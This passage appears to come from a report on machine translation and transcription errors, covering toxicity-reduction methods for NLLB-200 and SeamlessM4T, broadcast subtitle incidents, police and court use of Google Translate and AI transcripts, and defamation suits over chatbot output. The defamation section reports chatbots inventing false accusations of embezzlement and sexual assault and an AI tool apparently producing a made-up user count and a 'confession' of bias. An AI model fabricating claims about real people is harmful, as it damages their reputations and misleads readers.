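One test sentence was "I wanted to share with you that I'm a yuppie guy." The system's first Italian translation had the speaker call himself *un tizio stupido*, "a stupid guy". When *stupido* was barred, the system produced *un tizio yuppie*. This removed the insult and restored the speaker's meaning, since Italian also uses the word "yuppie".

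The researchers compared the two methods on the same small version of NLLB-200, translating from English into 144 languages. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, and higher is better:

| System | Added toxicity, HolisticBias | Added toxicity, FLORES-200 | BLEU, FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 alone | 0.407% | 0.592% | 17.96 |
| With ReSeTOX | 0.232% | 0.585% | 16.59 |
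| With MinTox | 0.030% | 0.033% | 17.29 |

On HolisticBias, MinTox removed 92 per cent of the detected toxicity, compared with 43 per cent for ReSeTOX. MinTox also lowered BLEU less. ReSeTOX kept only about 92 per cent of the original BLEU score in this test, well below the 99.5 per cent reported in its own paper.

This test favors MinTox, however, because it measures toxicity with the same word lists that MinTox uses to choose which words to bar. If MinTox replaces a listed word with an insult that isn't on the lists, that counts as a success. For example, the first Spanish translation of "I'm a redneck mother" had the speaker call herself *tonta* ("silly"), and MinTox changed this to *deshonesta* ("dishonest"), which many people would consider worse.

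The FLORES-200 result is even harder to interpret. In the earlier human check, most flags on encyclopaedia sentences were false alarms. If the same is true here, MinTox achieved much of its 94 per cent reduction by replacing correct words.

A human check gives better evidence that the method works. Native speakers on the research team read the Spanish translations of English speech that the detector had flagged. They confirmed 826 as toxic before MinTox was applied and 76 afterwards, a reduction of 91 per cent. The detector missed 17 of those 76, and 16 of the 17 contained *burro*, "donkey", used as an insult.

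With MinTox, toxic translations in Catalan fell from 231 to 22. Most of those 22 contained *porqueria* ("crap"), even though MinTox had banned the word. The ban covered only one way of building it from fragments, *por* + *quer* + *ia*, and the model used *por* + *qu* + *eria* instead. Banning every combination of fragments that spells the word should solve this.

The researchers also tried banning the whole word list in the second translation, not just the word they had found. This left less toxic language but took more computing and slightly lowered quality, so they kept the narrower ban. With that ban, MinTox takes little extra computing. At the rate in the table, it would retranslate only about one HolisticBias sentence in 250, though it has to search every translation for toxic words.

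### Barring words in speech translation

Costa-jussà and colleagues also applied MinTox to SeamlessM4T, which translates both speech and text. They tested it on HolisticBias and on FLEURS, a collection of recorded encyclopaedia sentences and their texts. The reductions in detected toxicity were:

| Type of translation | FLEURS, into English | FLEURS, out of English | HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|---|
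| Speech to text | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| Speech to speech | 47% | 25% | 49% |
| Text to speech | 54% | 24% | 26% |

MinTox was much less effective when the output was speech. SeamlessM4T first produces translated text, then converts it into units of sound and then into speech. MinTox bars words only from the text, so a mistake in the later steps can still produce an offensive word.

Some of the remaining toxicity may not have been in the audio. The researchers had to transcribe the spoken translations with Whisper to search them for toxic words, and Whisper makes errors. In one Catalan example, Whisper ran two words together and turned *mamà*, "mum", into a vulgar sexual term. The speaker in the English source had only said that she was an upper-class mother.

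### Use in newer systems

*Seamless* (2023) describes a later group of Meta speech translation systems that used both the training-data filter and MinTox. There is less evidence that systems from 2025 and 2026 still use these methods. Alastruey and colleagues measured added toxicity in Meta's 2026 translation models, but their section on the subject describes no step for removing it. The models may nevertheless have been trained on filtered data.

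Large language models often have broader safeguards that discourage any offensive output. These can stop a model from inventing an insult, but they were not designed for translation, where the correct output is sometimes offensive.

In April 2026 the South Korean broadcaster KBS streamed NASA's Artemis II launch live on YouTube with AI-translated subtitles, which rendered technical terms as Korean profanity. KBS apologised and promised stronger AI filtering, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *KBS AI Subtitle Error Broadcasts Profanity During Artemis II Launch* (2026).

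### When a filter cleans up what someone really said

A translation that softens a real insult misreports the sender too. This may benefit the sender, but a moderator who reads the softened version may dismiss the insulted person's justified complaint.

ReSeTOX is prone to this error because it reacts to toxic language in the translation without first checking whether the source contains any. MinTox does check, but its word lists can mislead it:

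| Source | First translation | What MinTox does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a yuppie guy" | Calls himself stupid | Translates again | Removes a false insult |
| A real insult that is on the source list | An equally strong insult | Keeps it | Preserves what the person said |
| A real insult missing from the source list | An equally strong insult | Translates again | May soften what the person said |
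| *Qué perra más bonita* | "What a pretty bitch" | Keeps it | Leaves a false insult in place |

The third case is most likely in languages with short lists, where the source could easily contain an insult that the detector misses. MinTox would then treat a faithful translation as an error.

The fourth is Marta's comment, because the Spanish list does include *perra*, which the detector found in the MinTox experiments. A strict training-data filter could make the problem worse. It would discard a correct pair that translates *perra* as "dog", because only the Spanish side contains a listed word, but keep a pair that translates it as "bitch".

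In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from softening real abuse when translating Singlish, a Singaporean creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They wanted to translate Singlish posts, including harmful ones, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil without losing their tone, partly to help moderators and to test the safety of AI systems.

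The researchers started with 20 Singlish sentences, some harmless and some abusive. Three language models translated each one into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and annotators chose the best version or wrote their own, over three rounds. The annotators kept nine of the models' Chinese translations, nine of the Tamil and only two of the Malay, where they often preferred informal spellings. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, examples from this collection along with each new sentence to translate.

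People rated 200 of the resulting translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone, and also rated the 20 chosen examples:

| Language | New translations | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Chinese and Malay results are encouraging, but raters found many Tamil translations too polite or emotionally flat, even when the basic meaning was right. Ge and colleagues point out that many Singlish expressions have no direct Tamil equivalent, so a safety filter may not be the only cause. Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and only two rated the Malay ones. The ratings did not cover translations made without the examples, so they can't show how much the examples helped.

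An automatic check did not reveal the Tamil problem. The researchers had the model translate the 20 examples back into Singlish and measured how similar the results were to the originals. Tamil scored 80.5, slightly higher than Malay and Chinese, although people later rated the Tamil translations much lower. A model can probably turn a polite translation back into a rude sentence, particularly if it associates Singlish with informal language.

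People soften insults too. The researchers noticed that the annotators who chose the examples, volunteers from public-sector organisations, applied stricter moral standards when they wrote their own translations.

### Filters, labels and links to the original

Caption software can hide words on a list after it has produced a transcript, usually by replacing them with asterisks or leaving a gap. Viewers don't see the slur, but those who see asterisks will probably assume that the speaker swore. If the speaker did swear, the filter also withholds the word from deaf viewers while everyone else hears it. The filter also has to be on before the captions are made. Delta College's captions kept a false slur because they already existed when Zoom switched its filter on.

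A marker such as "[unclear]" would be fairer when a word has a low confidence score, but it would not help with false obscenities that recognisers give high confidence scores.

A website can also label its translations as automatic. None of the translation and transcription studies described so far tested whether such a label changes what readers believe a person said. The closest evidence is Hohenstein and Jung's experiment, in which people who knew about AI suggestions blamed their partner less when the conversation went badly. But those people were deciding whom to blame, and had no reason to doubt what the messages said.

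Real cases suggest that people don't always question a harmful sentence, even when they know software produced it. Ann James knew that she was reading a translation and had it checked. The Israeli police presumably knew too, but they arrested the construction worker anyway. A general label doesn't show which sentence is wrong, and readers may stop noticing it if it appears on every post. Researchers could test whether labels help by showing people the same false insult with and without one, then asking whether they think the apparent author wrote it.

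A link to the original lets readers check the output against it. This is most useful for speech, because anyone who understands the language can play a few seconds of a recording. A link to an Arabic post is less helpful to someone who can't read Arabic, but they can show it to someone who can.

The measures would have helped to different degrees in three real cases:

| Measure | KBS's profanity | Facebook's "attack them" | NHK's name for the islands |
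|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity filter | Could have hidden it | No help | No help |
| Label | A general warning | A general warning | A general warning |
| Access to the original | Useful to viewers who understood it | Useful to an Arabic speaker | Useful to viewers who could follow the English |
| Human review before publication | Difficult during a live broadcast | Would probably have caught it | Difficult during a live broadcast |
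| Withdrawing the service | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |

Human review is the only one of these that could have caught all three errors and still left readers with a translation. Reviewing every post is impractical, but a broadcaster could at least delay recorded programmes until someone has read the subtitles.

### NHK ends its subtitle service

On 10 February 2025, NHK's English-language television news reported on a Japan-US summit and China's reaction to it. Software translated the broadcast's English subtitles into other languages, as AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains. An employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles used China's name for the disputed Senkaku Islands. One read "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", according to AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu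 Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

NHK ended the service the same day. Two days later NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the translations had proved unstable and that "it is not an appropriate service for NHK". But he also said that NHK urgently needed to develop its own AI system.

NHK might have been able to use a narrower remedy, because software that can block an obscenity can also block a place name. But requiring the Japanese name in every subtitle would have caused a new error whenever a Chinese official named the islands. If the official said "Diaoyu" and the subtitle read "Senkaku", the official would appear to use Japan's name for territory that China claims. The software would therefore have had to take account of who was speaking.

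Withdrawing the service avoided that difficulty, but it was a serious loss for viewers. The service had run since 2020 and covered nine languages when it ended. People who relied on the Portuguese or Ukrainian subtitles lost them because of an error in the Chinese ones.

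## Machine translations and transcripts as evidence in police work and courts

When police or courts use machine transcripts and translations, disputes may arise over what a person said, as when a transcript contains a confession, or what a person understood, as when a driver answers "yes" to a question that software has translated. A court must then decide whether it may consider the machine's version (its admissibility) and, if so, how far to believe it (its weight).

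Two American rulings on Google Translate concern consent to a search and deal mainly with what the driver understood. Neither driver was alleged to have said anything offensive.

### "Can I find the car?"

On 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on a Kansas highway because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. According to *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, Wolting typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Wolting thought the answer was yes, searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

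American police generally need a warrant for a search unless the person consents. The prosecution must prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Cruz-Zamora said he had not understood the question and asked the court to suppress the drugs, that is, to bar the prosecution from using them as evidence.

Google Translate turns "Can I search the car" into *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* and translates that back into English as "Can I find the car". *Buscar* means to look for something, and Spanish has other verbs, such as *registrar*, for going through a car's contents. The software had to select one of two meanings of "search", as it did with Marta's *perra*, but here it misreported the trooper.

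Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in those words. Sara Gardner, who had reviewed the video, counted nine occasions when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Gardner also testified that Google Translate cannot take context into account. That is too strong, since translation models do use the surrounding words, but a typed five-word question gave the software very little context.

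The car's camera recorded the conversation but not the laptop screen, so nobody could establish what Wolting had typed or what Cruz-Zamora had read. Shortly before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora said something about the front of the car and "I'm going to look for it". He may have been puzzling over *buscar*, although the court did not draw that conclusion. Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora replied, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." The judge, Carlos Murguia, could not tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to.

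The prosecution argued that even if the consent was invalid, Wolting had relied on the software in good faith and the mistake was Google's. It added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either. Murguia disagreed and suppressed the drugs. He thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when an officer has more reliable options.

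### "See" or "search"

In December 2018 Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on Interstate 80 in Pennsylvania. They spoke into Google Translate on Hoy's phone, passing it back and forth. If either paused mid-sentence, the app stopped recording and started translating.

The Superior Court of Pennsylvania's opinion in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates* (2021) describes long Spanish answers that translation software turned into brief nonsense or did not translate at all. One translation included the words "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". A large toy bear lay on top of the luggage, so the garbled words were probably an innocent explanation that the bear was a present.

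Hoy then asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said "sí", walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed instead to a black duffel bag and gestured for him to open it. The bag contained marijuana, and Hoy found about 39 pounds altogether.

The trial court suppressed the evidence. A panel of the Superior Court reversed that decision in 2020, but the court withdrew the panel's ruling, reheard the case before nine judges and upheld the suppression. The judges stressed that Hoy knew the app made mistakes and had a Spanish consent form in his car that he never offered. They also criticised him for saying "see" instead of a more precise word such as "search". "See" was ambiguous in Hoy's own English, so even a perfect translation would have kept the ambiguity.

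The decision rested partly on the software and partly on Hoy's conduct. Hoy had kept Carmenates's documents, left him standing in the cold without a jacket and never told him he could refuse.

A Texas case with almost the same Spanish phrase, *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), ended differently. Murguia distinguished it because that driver had responded to a question in English:

| Case | How the officer asked | What the driver did | Could the prosecution use the evidence? |
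|---|---|---|---|
| *Cruz-Zamora* | Typed a question into Google Translate | Said yes after repeated confusion | No |
| *Carmenates* | Asked through a phone app to "see" the luggage | Said "sí", then opened the bag the trooper pointed at | No |
| *Salas Antuna* | Asked in English, then said "Puedo buscar?" | Opened the trunk | Yes |

Courts have no simple rule against evidence obtained with Google Translate. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports a case from October 2021 in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania agreed that the software was not good enough but still let prosecutors use the fentanyl that police had found.

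### From consent to an alleged threat

The drugs in these cases existed regardless of what the drivers had understood. But when police suspect a threat, the translation may be the only evidence of a crime, so checking it first is even more important.

In the United States, a false translation could lead to an arrest even if it could never support a conviction. At trial, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made the threat, and a doubtful translation would weaken its case. Police need much less evidence to make an arrest, and courts allow them to make reasonable mistakes about facts.

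By analogy, Murguia's reasoning suggests that an officer could use software to find out roughly what a post is about, but should not arrest its author based on that when someone who reads the language is available. Neither consent case decided this, and American rulings do not bind police elsewhere, including those who arrested the construction worker over "good morning" in 2017. Suppressing evidence would not have helped him anyway, because he was never on trial.

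Software can also distort a confession by mistranslating the officer's question. The suspect may then give a truthful answer to a question the officer did not ask, and the English transcript would show that "yes" as a reply to the officer's original question. An interpreter who checked only the suspect's answers would miss the error, so the interpreter also has to see the questions as the suspect heard or read them.

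### One word in a police interview

Transcription errors can also affect a suspect's rights when everyone speaks the same language. In *U.S. v. Smith*, police in Michigan interviewed a man the day after arresting him, and prosecutors later supplied an AI-generated transcript that quoted him as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that the man had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" (ruling of 15 June 2026, quoted in eDiscovery Today, 2026).

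The software got seven of the eight words right, but it turned a question into something much closer to a demand. Police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer. Berg found that Smith had not clearly asked for one, and allowed the prosecution to use the interview.

This error would have helped the defendant, so misreporting does not always favour the police. Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, argues that courts have made the right to a lawyer far too hard to invoke, a criticism of the legal test that would apply even if the transcript were perfect.

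Berg could correct the error because he had the recording and knew that no court reporter had checked the transcript. The prosecution had provided the transcript only to help listeners follow the audio.

### Correct words under the wrong name

On 23 July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals decided *Williams v. State*, the appeal of a man convicted of selling drugs to someone who later died of an overdose. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* reports that Judge Paul Felix used a footnote to criticise the official trial transcript. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) reproduces the footnote, which lists typing errors that changed the meaning, incorrect names and three passages under the wrong speaker:

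- A motion, presumably from the prosecution, appeared as the trial court's words.
- An objection, presumably from Williams's side, appeared as the bailiff's.
- The prosecution's closing argument appeared as the trial court's.

Felix wrote that generative AI "may have assisted with the preparation of this transcript". He inferred this from the types of error, but a careless human typist could have made the same errors. They did not prevent the court from reviewing the case, which had ended in a 40-year sentence.

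Each of these mistakes could matter in another appeal. A judge looks biased if the transcript attributes the prosecution's closing argument to them. Recording a defence objection under the bailiff's name could make it seem that the defence never objected, and appeal courts often refuse to consider a complaint that the defence did not raise at trial.

Speaker diarisation is the process by which software works out who spoke when. A typical system does it in five steps:

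1. It finds the parts of the recording that contain speech and cuts them into short pieces.
2. It converts each piece into numbers that represent the sound of the voice.
3. It groups pieces with similar numbers and labels each group, for example as "Speaker 2".
4. It matches the labels to the words by comparing their times in the recording.
5. A person or another program replaces the labels with names.

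A short answer such as "no" gives the second step little sound to work with. When two people talk at once, their combined sound may not match either voice. Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* also mentions similar voices and people speaking away from the microphone. Prevail sells transcription services and has an interest in stressing these problems, but its suggestion to record each remote participant on a separate channel is sensible because it leaves the software much less to work out. A mistake in the fifth step can put one person's name on everything another person said.

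Suppose a detective reads out the words a witness attributes to a suspect, "I'm going to kill him", and the suspect replies, "I never said that." If transcription software swaps the speaker labels, the transcript falsely shows the suspect making the threat and the detective denying it. The word error rate is still zero, because every word is correct.

The *Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026) already require the court reporter to certify that a transcript is correct, and allow the reporter to mark speech as "indiscernible". This is more honest than guessing, as speech recognisers often do. Lawyers can ask for corrections, but Simple Justice points out that many do not remember exactly who said what, and that a new lawyer on appeal was not there to hear it.

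### Whose statement is a translation?

Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts often exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it. But prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own statements. That rule is hard to apply when a suspect confesses in Spanish and the officer hears only an interpreter's English.

Many federal courts treat the interpreter as a "language conduit" or as the suspect's agent, so the English words count as the suspect's own. Ross (2014) explains in *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements* that this leaves no separate speaker to cross-examine. Xu (2014) adds in *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* that courts often first ask whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or there is reason to doubt the translation. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed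 with the conduit view. It reasoned that an interpreter has to analyse the statement independently, so the English version is the interpreter's statement and the defendant has a right to question the interpreter.

State courts disagree as well. According to Midpage's *State v. Lopez-Ramos*, Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the translated words from a police interview counted as Lopez-Ramos's own, even though Spanish was only his second language and the prosecution had never verified who the interpreter was or where the interpreter had been during the interview. Oregon's Supreme Court had rejected the conduit theory in 2008, in a case where a bilingual school tutor had interpreted for an alleged victim. The court treated the interpreted statements as two layers of hearsay, one from the alleged victim and one from the tutor, according to the Library of Defense, a guide for Oregon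 defence lawyers.

None of these cases decided how courts should treat software. Carmenates had originally objected to the use of any statements attributed to him through Google Translate, but he withdrew the hearsay objection. The Pennsylvania court held that he could still challenge the translations' reliability, because reliability affected their weight as evidence. It did not have to decide whether the translations were his statements.

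One argument for admitting software's output as evidence is that it is like an instrument reading. *Machine Testimony* describes a case in which Google Earth placed a marker on a map from GPS coordinates. A federal appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, though it would have been if a person had placed it. The court thought the rules of authentication, which require proof that evidence is what it appears to be, could address concerns about the machine's accuracy. Translation software would also easily pass one of the tests for treating a human interpreter as a conduit for the speaker's words, because it has no motive to lie.

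But a set of coordinates identifies one place, whereas *buscar* was only one possible translation of "search". Software has to choose between possible translations, as an interpreter does, but it can't explain its choices under questioning. At Cruz-Zamora's hearing, Gardner could point out that *¿Cómo?*, which Garcia had translated as "How?", can also mean "What do you mean?" Passing the test for honesty also proves little, because the main danger with software is error. When a speech recogniser invents text, as Whisper has done, it isn't acting as a conduit for the speaker's words.

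The instrument argument is also least useful when the original survives, because a qualified person can translate it instead. If the original is lost, the machine's version becomes more valuable to the prosecution and much harder for the defence to challenge. A court that admits the machine's version should at least require evidence that the software is accurate for that language and kind of speech.

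### Official guidance

In 2025 the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American organisation that advises courts, published *Machine Translation: Considerations and Cautions for Courts*. According to Kaplan's (2026) summary on an interpreting company's website, *Why Courts Are Warning Against Using Google Translate for Legal Matters*, NCSC advises courts never to use machine translation for courtroom interactions or to communicate legal rights. The guidance covers chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as dedicated translation systems. NCSC also tells courts to review their use of these tools regularly, which makes sense because the software keeps changing. The guidance is not binding, and it is written for courts rather than for police at the roadside.

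Indiana Courts (2010) quotes an older standard for recordings from the state Supreme Court, that "the best evidence of the conversation is the tape itself". The case, *Romo v. State*, involved Spanish recordings of drug deals, which the jury could not understand. The Indiana Lawyer's *Translated transcripts necessary for jury* reports that the appeals court therefore allowed jurors to use English transcripts. A police interpreter, a prosecutor's translator and one of the people on the recordings had helped compare those transcripts with the audio and correct them. A judge can catch a mistake like the one in *Smith* by listening, but jurors who don't know the language depend entirely on that kind of check.

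### Before anyone acts on the words

Police should keep the original post or recording, including each speaker's separate audio channel if there is one. When they use translation software in an interview, they should save what each person typed or said and what the software displayed or read aloud. The missing record of Wolting's questions was a large part of the prosecution's problem in *Cruz-Zamora*.

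A qualified person should check the original before police arrest someone, search their property or take any other coercive step because of a machine translation or transcript. The checker should read or listen to the original before seeing the machine's version, since a transcript can influence what people believe they hear. If a threat seems too urgent to wait, officers can phone an interpreter while they locate the person. Officers need to know that this help exists. Wolting, for example, testified that he did not know a live translator was available to him.

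Police and court reporters should also disclose which software they used, what it produced and who checked it. The judge in *Smith* knew that he was reading an unverified AI transcript and consulted the recording, while the judges in *Williams* had to guess from the mistakes how theirs had been made.

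## Who is liable for words a person never said

In the police and court cases, machine translations and transcripts served as evidence about other matters. A person suing over the false words themselves would usually sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Courts developed defamation law for human authors and have only begun to apply it to software.

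### What the person has to prove

Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge's ruling about a chatbot's false statements, lists five elements of defamation. Marta, whose compliment about a dog became an insult, might argue them like this:

| Element | Marta's argument |
|---|---|
| The statement is defamatory | The site shows her insulting a neighbour, which makes her look spiteful |
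| Someone else received it (publication) | The neighbour read it |
| It refers to her | Her name is beside it |
| The reader would understand it as damaging | "Bitch" is plainly an insult |
| It caused injury | The neighbour now avoids her |

Marta would be suing over the claim that she wrote the insult, a factual claim that anyone who reads Spanish can show is false. The insult itself seems to be a statement about the neighbour, and "bitch" is an opinion, not a fact.

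Falsely attributing a threat to someone is more serious, because making threats can be a crime. Delaware presumes harm from certain kinds of defamatory statements, traditionally including accusations of crime. Tennessee requires proof of harm, though humiliation or distress can be enough.

American plaintiffs must also prove that the defendant was at fault. A private person generally must show at least negligence (a lack of reasonable care). A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Despite the name, it does not require spite. The Supreme Court has declined to reconsider this rule. According to Techdirt's *actual malice* archive, the Court refused in mid-2026 to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had sued CNN for not airing more of what he said.

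Fault is the hardest element to prove against a software company, because probably nobody who works there ever saw the sentence.

### Three possible defendants

The misreported person could sue the developer, the platform that displayed the words, or someone who repeated them:

| Defendant | Example | Argument for liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The maker of a chatbot that invents a quotation | Its system composed the words | Nobody there knew about the sentence |
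| Platform | A social network that translates a comment | It put the words under the person's name | American law may protect it |
| Publisher or user | A newspaper that prints the quotation | A person chose to publish it and could have checked | They may have honestly believed it |

One company can be both developer and platform, as Meta is when it translates posts on Facebook.

AEI, an American think tank, thinks a lawsuit against a newspaper that prints a chatbot's falsehood has better odds than one against the chatbot's maker. It considers this good policy because it encourages developers to reduce errors and journalists to check facts. This reasoning applies less well to translations. When a website shows Marta's neighbour a false insult, no journalist checks the text first, so there may be nobody else to sue.

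People who repeat a falsehood generally can't escape liability by naming their source. A user who posts "ChatGPT says he called her a slut" has repeated the accusation, although naming ChatGPT may make some readers doubt it.

### Why a false quotation can injure the speaker

*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* is the leading American ruling on false quotations. The Supreme Court identified two ways they can damage a reputation. A quotation can make a false claim about the speaker, as when an official appears to admit to a conviction that never happened. Or it can suggest an unpleasant trait or attitude the speaker doesn't have, whether or not its content is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a journalist had invented the remark, it could have damaged Lennon's reputation whether or not the Beatles were more popular.

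False slurs and threats are mainly of the second kind. The Court wrote that a "self-condemnatory quotation may carry more force than criticism by another".

Masson argued that a journalist who knowingly changes a quotation, other than to correct its grammar, has published a knowing falsehood. The Court rejected this because journalists routinely tidy up speech and reconstruct it from notes. It also rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which protected any "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own, so a journalist can't defend them as an interpretation.

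The Court chose a test between these two. An altered quotation is false, for the purpose of proving actual malice, only if the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The justices compared six published passages with Malcolm's tapes and decided that a jury could find a material change in five. These are four of the six:

| On the tapes | In the article | Could a jury find a material change? |
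|---|---|---|
| Masson was "much too junior" for senior analysts to be seen with | He was like an "intellectual gigolo" | Yes |
| Freud's library was "priceless"; elsewhere, he talked of great parties | Freud's house would be a place of "sex, women, fun" | Yes, but it was a closer question |
| He added an attack on psychoanalysis to a lecture because "it was true" | "I don't know why I put it in" | Yes |
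| He "just liked" the name Moussaieff | "It sounded better" | No |

Another of the six consisted largely of real words. Masson had described a colleague urging him to keep quiet because it was honourable, would save face and might get him his job back. The article kept only the appeal to honour, followed by Masson's remark that the colleague "had the wrong man", so he seemed to be rejecting honour. A summariser that copies a person's words accurately but leaves some out could cause the same problem.

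Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, disagreed with part of the test. White thought that a journalist who knowingly attributes words to someone who didn't say them has already published a known falsehood, and that a jury should decide whether the misquotation was libellous.

### An invented insult and a harsher paraphrase

Invented insults usually meet the *Masson* test easily. The meaning changes if a man writes "good morning" and the software outputs "attack them", or if a candidate names a street and appears to use a racial slur. But if someone swears at a colleague and the software substitutes an obscenity of similar strength, the change is probably immaterial.

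A harsher paraphrase requires a closer comparison. Suppose a councillor says, "The mayor should explain where the money went", and a chatbot puts one of these sentences in quotation marks:

- "The mayor must account for the money" is a little stronger but makes the same demand.
- "The mayor is hiding what happened to the money" turns a request for information into an accusation.
- "The mayor is a thief" accuses the mayor of a crime.

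The first is probably not a material change, and the middle one is debatable. The last almost certainly is material, because it makes the councillor look reckless as well as hostile. The false "turncoats" quotation attributed to Poilievre raises a similar difficulty, because his real words were harsh too.

To win, Masson had to prove that Malcolm had materially changed his quotations and had done so knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court had to assume she had acted knowingly or recklessly when deciding whether he could have a trial. That was easier to believe because she had the tapes and no tight deadline. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* reports that Masson still lost, after a second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory but did not find the recklessness the law required.

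A reporter who copies a quotation from an AI tool may be harder to sue than Malcolm was, because the reporter may believe the quotation is real. To prove recklessness, a public figure must show that the author seriously doubted the quotation or knew that it was probably false. A reporter who had caught the same tool inventing quotations before would have a weaker defence. A private person may only need to show that a careful reporter would have checked. The law also varies by country. Canada, for example, does not apply the actual malice rule.

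### Walters v. OpenAI

The first major American ruling on a chatbot's false statements favoured the developer. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT generated a false claim that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial.

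Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as "actual facts". According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, Riehl had received messages from ChatGPT saying that it could not open the complaint and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms also warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce made-up information. He found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that he admitted he had not believed it.

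Walters also failed to prove fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, she wrote, a developer could not operate such a system at all, "no matter the care it took" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done and did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who called the company's precautions industry-leading. Cason considered Walters a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence of that either.

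Walters conceded that the output had caused him no actual damage. ABA Journal reports that he could not obtain punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also argued that it had not published the statement, because its terms make users responsible for what ChatGPT produces for them. None of Cason's three grounds depended on this argument. She had earlier refused to dismiss the case when OpenAI raised the publication argument, but Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court did not explain why.

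The case was so weak that it settles little. Eric Goldman's blog points out that if warnings about hallucinations are a complete defence, nobody can win this kind of lawsuit. It also questions the use of industry standards, because a company as large as OpenAI mostly sets them itself.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man in the leg. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026.

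At that stage, the judge had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and decide only whether he could possibly win. Google also accepted, for the purpose of its motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore lets Starbuck gather evidence but does not find Google liable.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He said that two people had approached him about false claims from Google's AI, and that the AI had produced a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not reasonably call the AI a habitual liar and also rely on its output. Adams accepted the allegation for now because it was possible that the system kept count. The AI's statement is poor evidence, however, because a chatbot can invent a precise number as easily as a quotation.

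Adams distinguished *Walters* on two points:

- Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. It is enough that a reader would understand it as defamatory.
- Cason had evidence about the warnings that Riehl saw. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet shown what warnings Google displayed, where they appeared or who saw them.

To show fault, Starbuck relied partly on two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck must eventually show that particular people at Google had this knowledge, because American law does not let him attribute it to the company as a whole.

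He also alleged that the AI had confessed to a deliberate bias against him. Adams called this theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The allegation has the same weakness as the user count.

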